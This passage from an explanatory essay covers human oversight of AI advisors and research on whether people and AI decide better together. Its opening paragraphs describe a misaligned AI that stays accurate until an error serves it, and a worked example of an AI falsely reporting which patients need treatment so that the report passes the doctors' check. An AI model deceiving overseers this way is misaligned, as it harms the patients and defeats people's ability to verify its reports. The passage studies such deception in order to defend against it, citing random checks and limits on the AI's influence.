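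Deliberate failures undermine the calculation more seriously, because neither the 60% nor the $10,000 applies if a saboteur or a misaligned advisor chooses which cases go wrong. The past error rate is a poor guide too, since such a system can be accurate for years until an error would serve its purpose. Random checks stop it from predicting which decisions someone will examine, but the checks must be able to reveal a deliberate error.

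*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) gives an example in which checking an AI's report against reliable data does not expose a false report. Doctors know that 40% of patients need a risky treatment. They give an AI a new attribute that divides every 1,000 patients into groups of 600 and 400, and ask how it relates to the need for treatment. The patients who need it are actually the 400, but the AI reports that two-thirds of the 600 need it and none of the 400 do. That makes 400 patients in every 1,000, which matches the 40% the doctors already know, so the report passes the check. The doctors then treat the 600, who do not need it, and leave the other 400 untreated.

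Somebody could catch this lie later by comparing the patients' outcomes with the AI's report, but would have to do so before too many people had suffered. Fudenberg and Liang propose limiting how many patients the AI can influence. If 25% of patients need the treatment and the AI can single out only 1% of all patients, it can cause at most that 1% to get the wrong treatment. The limit also reduces how much an honest AI can help.

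### Whether people and AI do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 on how people combine their own judgement with an AI's. On average, people with an AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23 standard deviations.

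People and the AI together did better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. In one set of experiments, people detected fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73% and the two together with 69%. With photographs of birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%.

These results roughly match the invented example. In the hotel task, people lost four percentage points by not always deferring, just as the supervisor with 80% accuracy loses by overriding a better advisor. In the bird task, people must also have known something about which cases they were good at, since they could not have reached 90% by always deferring to the AI or always ignoring it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

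That analysis mostly covered older kinds of AI. The same team has since built a system that automatically updates it with studies of generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) report a similar pattern from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure is based on only 54 experiments, because most studies didn't test the AI alone. Leaving out the most unusual experiments reduces the shortfall to 0.20. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but we can't tell from this comparison whether dividing the work was the cause.

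AI agents found the papers, decided which to include and extracted the numbers for the new analysis. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check rather than a formal test of reliability. An agent from another company's model family agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions about full papers, but the researchers acknowledge that different models can make the same mistakes.

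Neither analysis gives separate figures for cases where the AI was wrong, so they are better evidence of whether people override it too often or too rarely overall than of how well people catch corrupted advice.

The experiments may also have given people too little chance to learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) found that only ten of the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. Among experiments in which the AI explained its advice, people and the AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone when people got no such feedback. With feedback they did 0.30 better, though that estimate is uncertain enough that there may be no benefit.

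A supervisor would need feedback to learn how accurate she and the advisor are, and in which cases her own evidence is decisive. But none of the 74 papers compared the same task with and without feedback, so the difference could have other causes.
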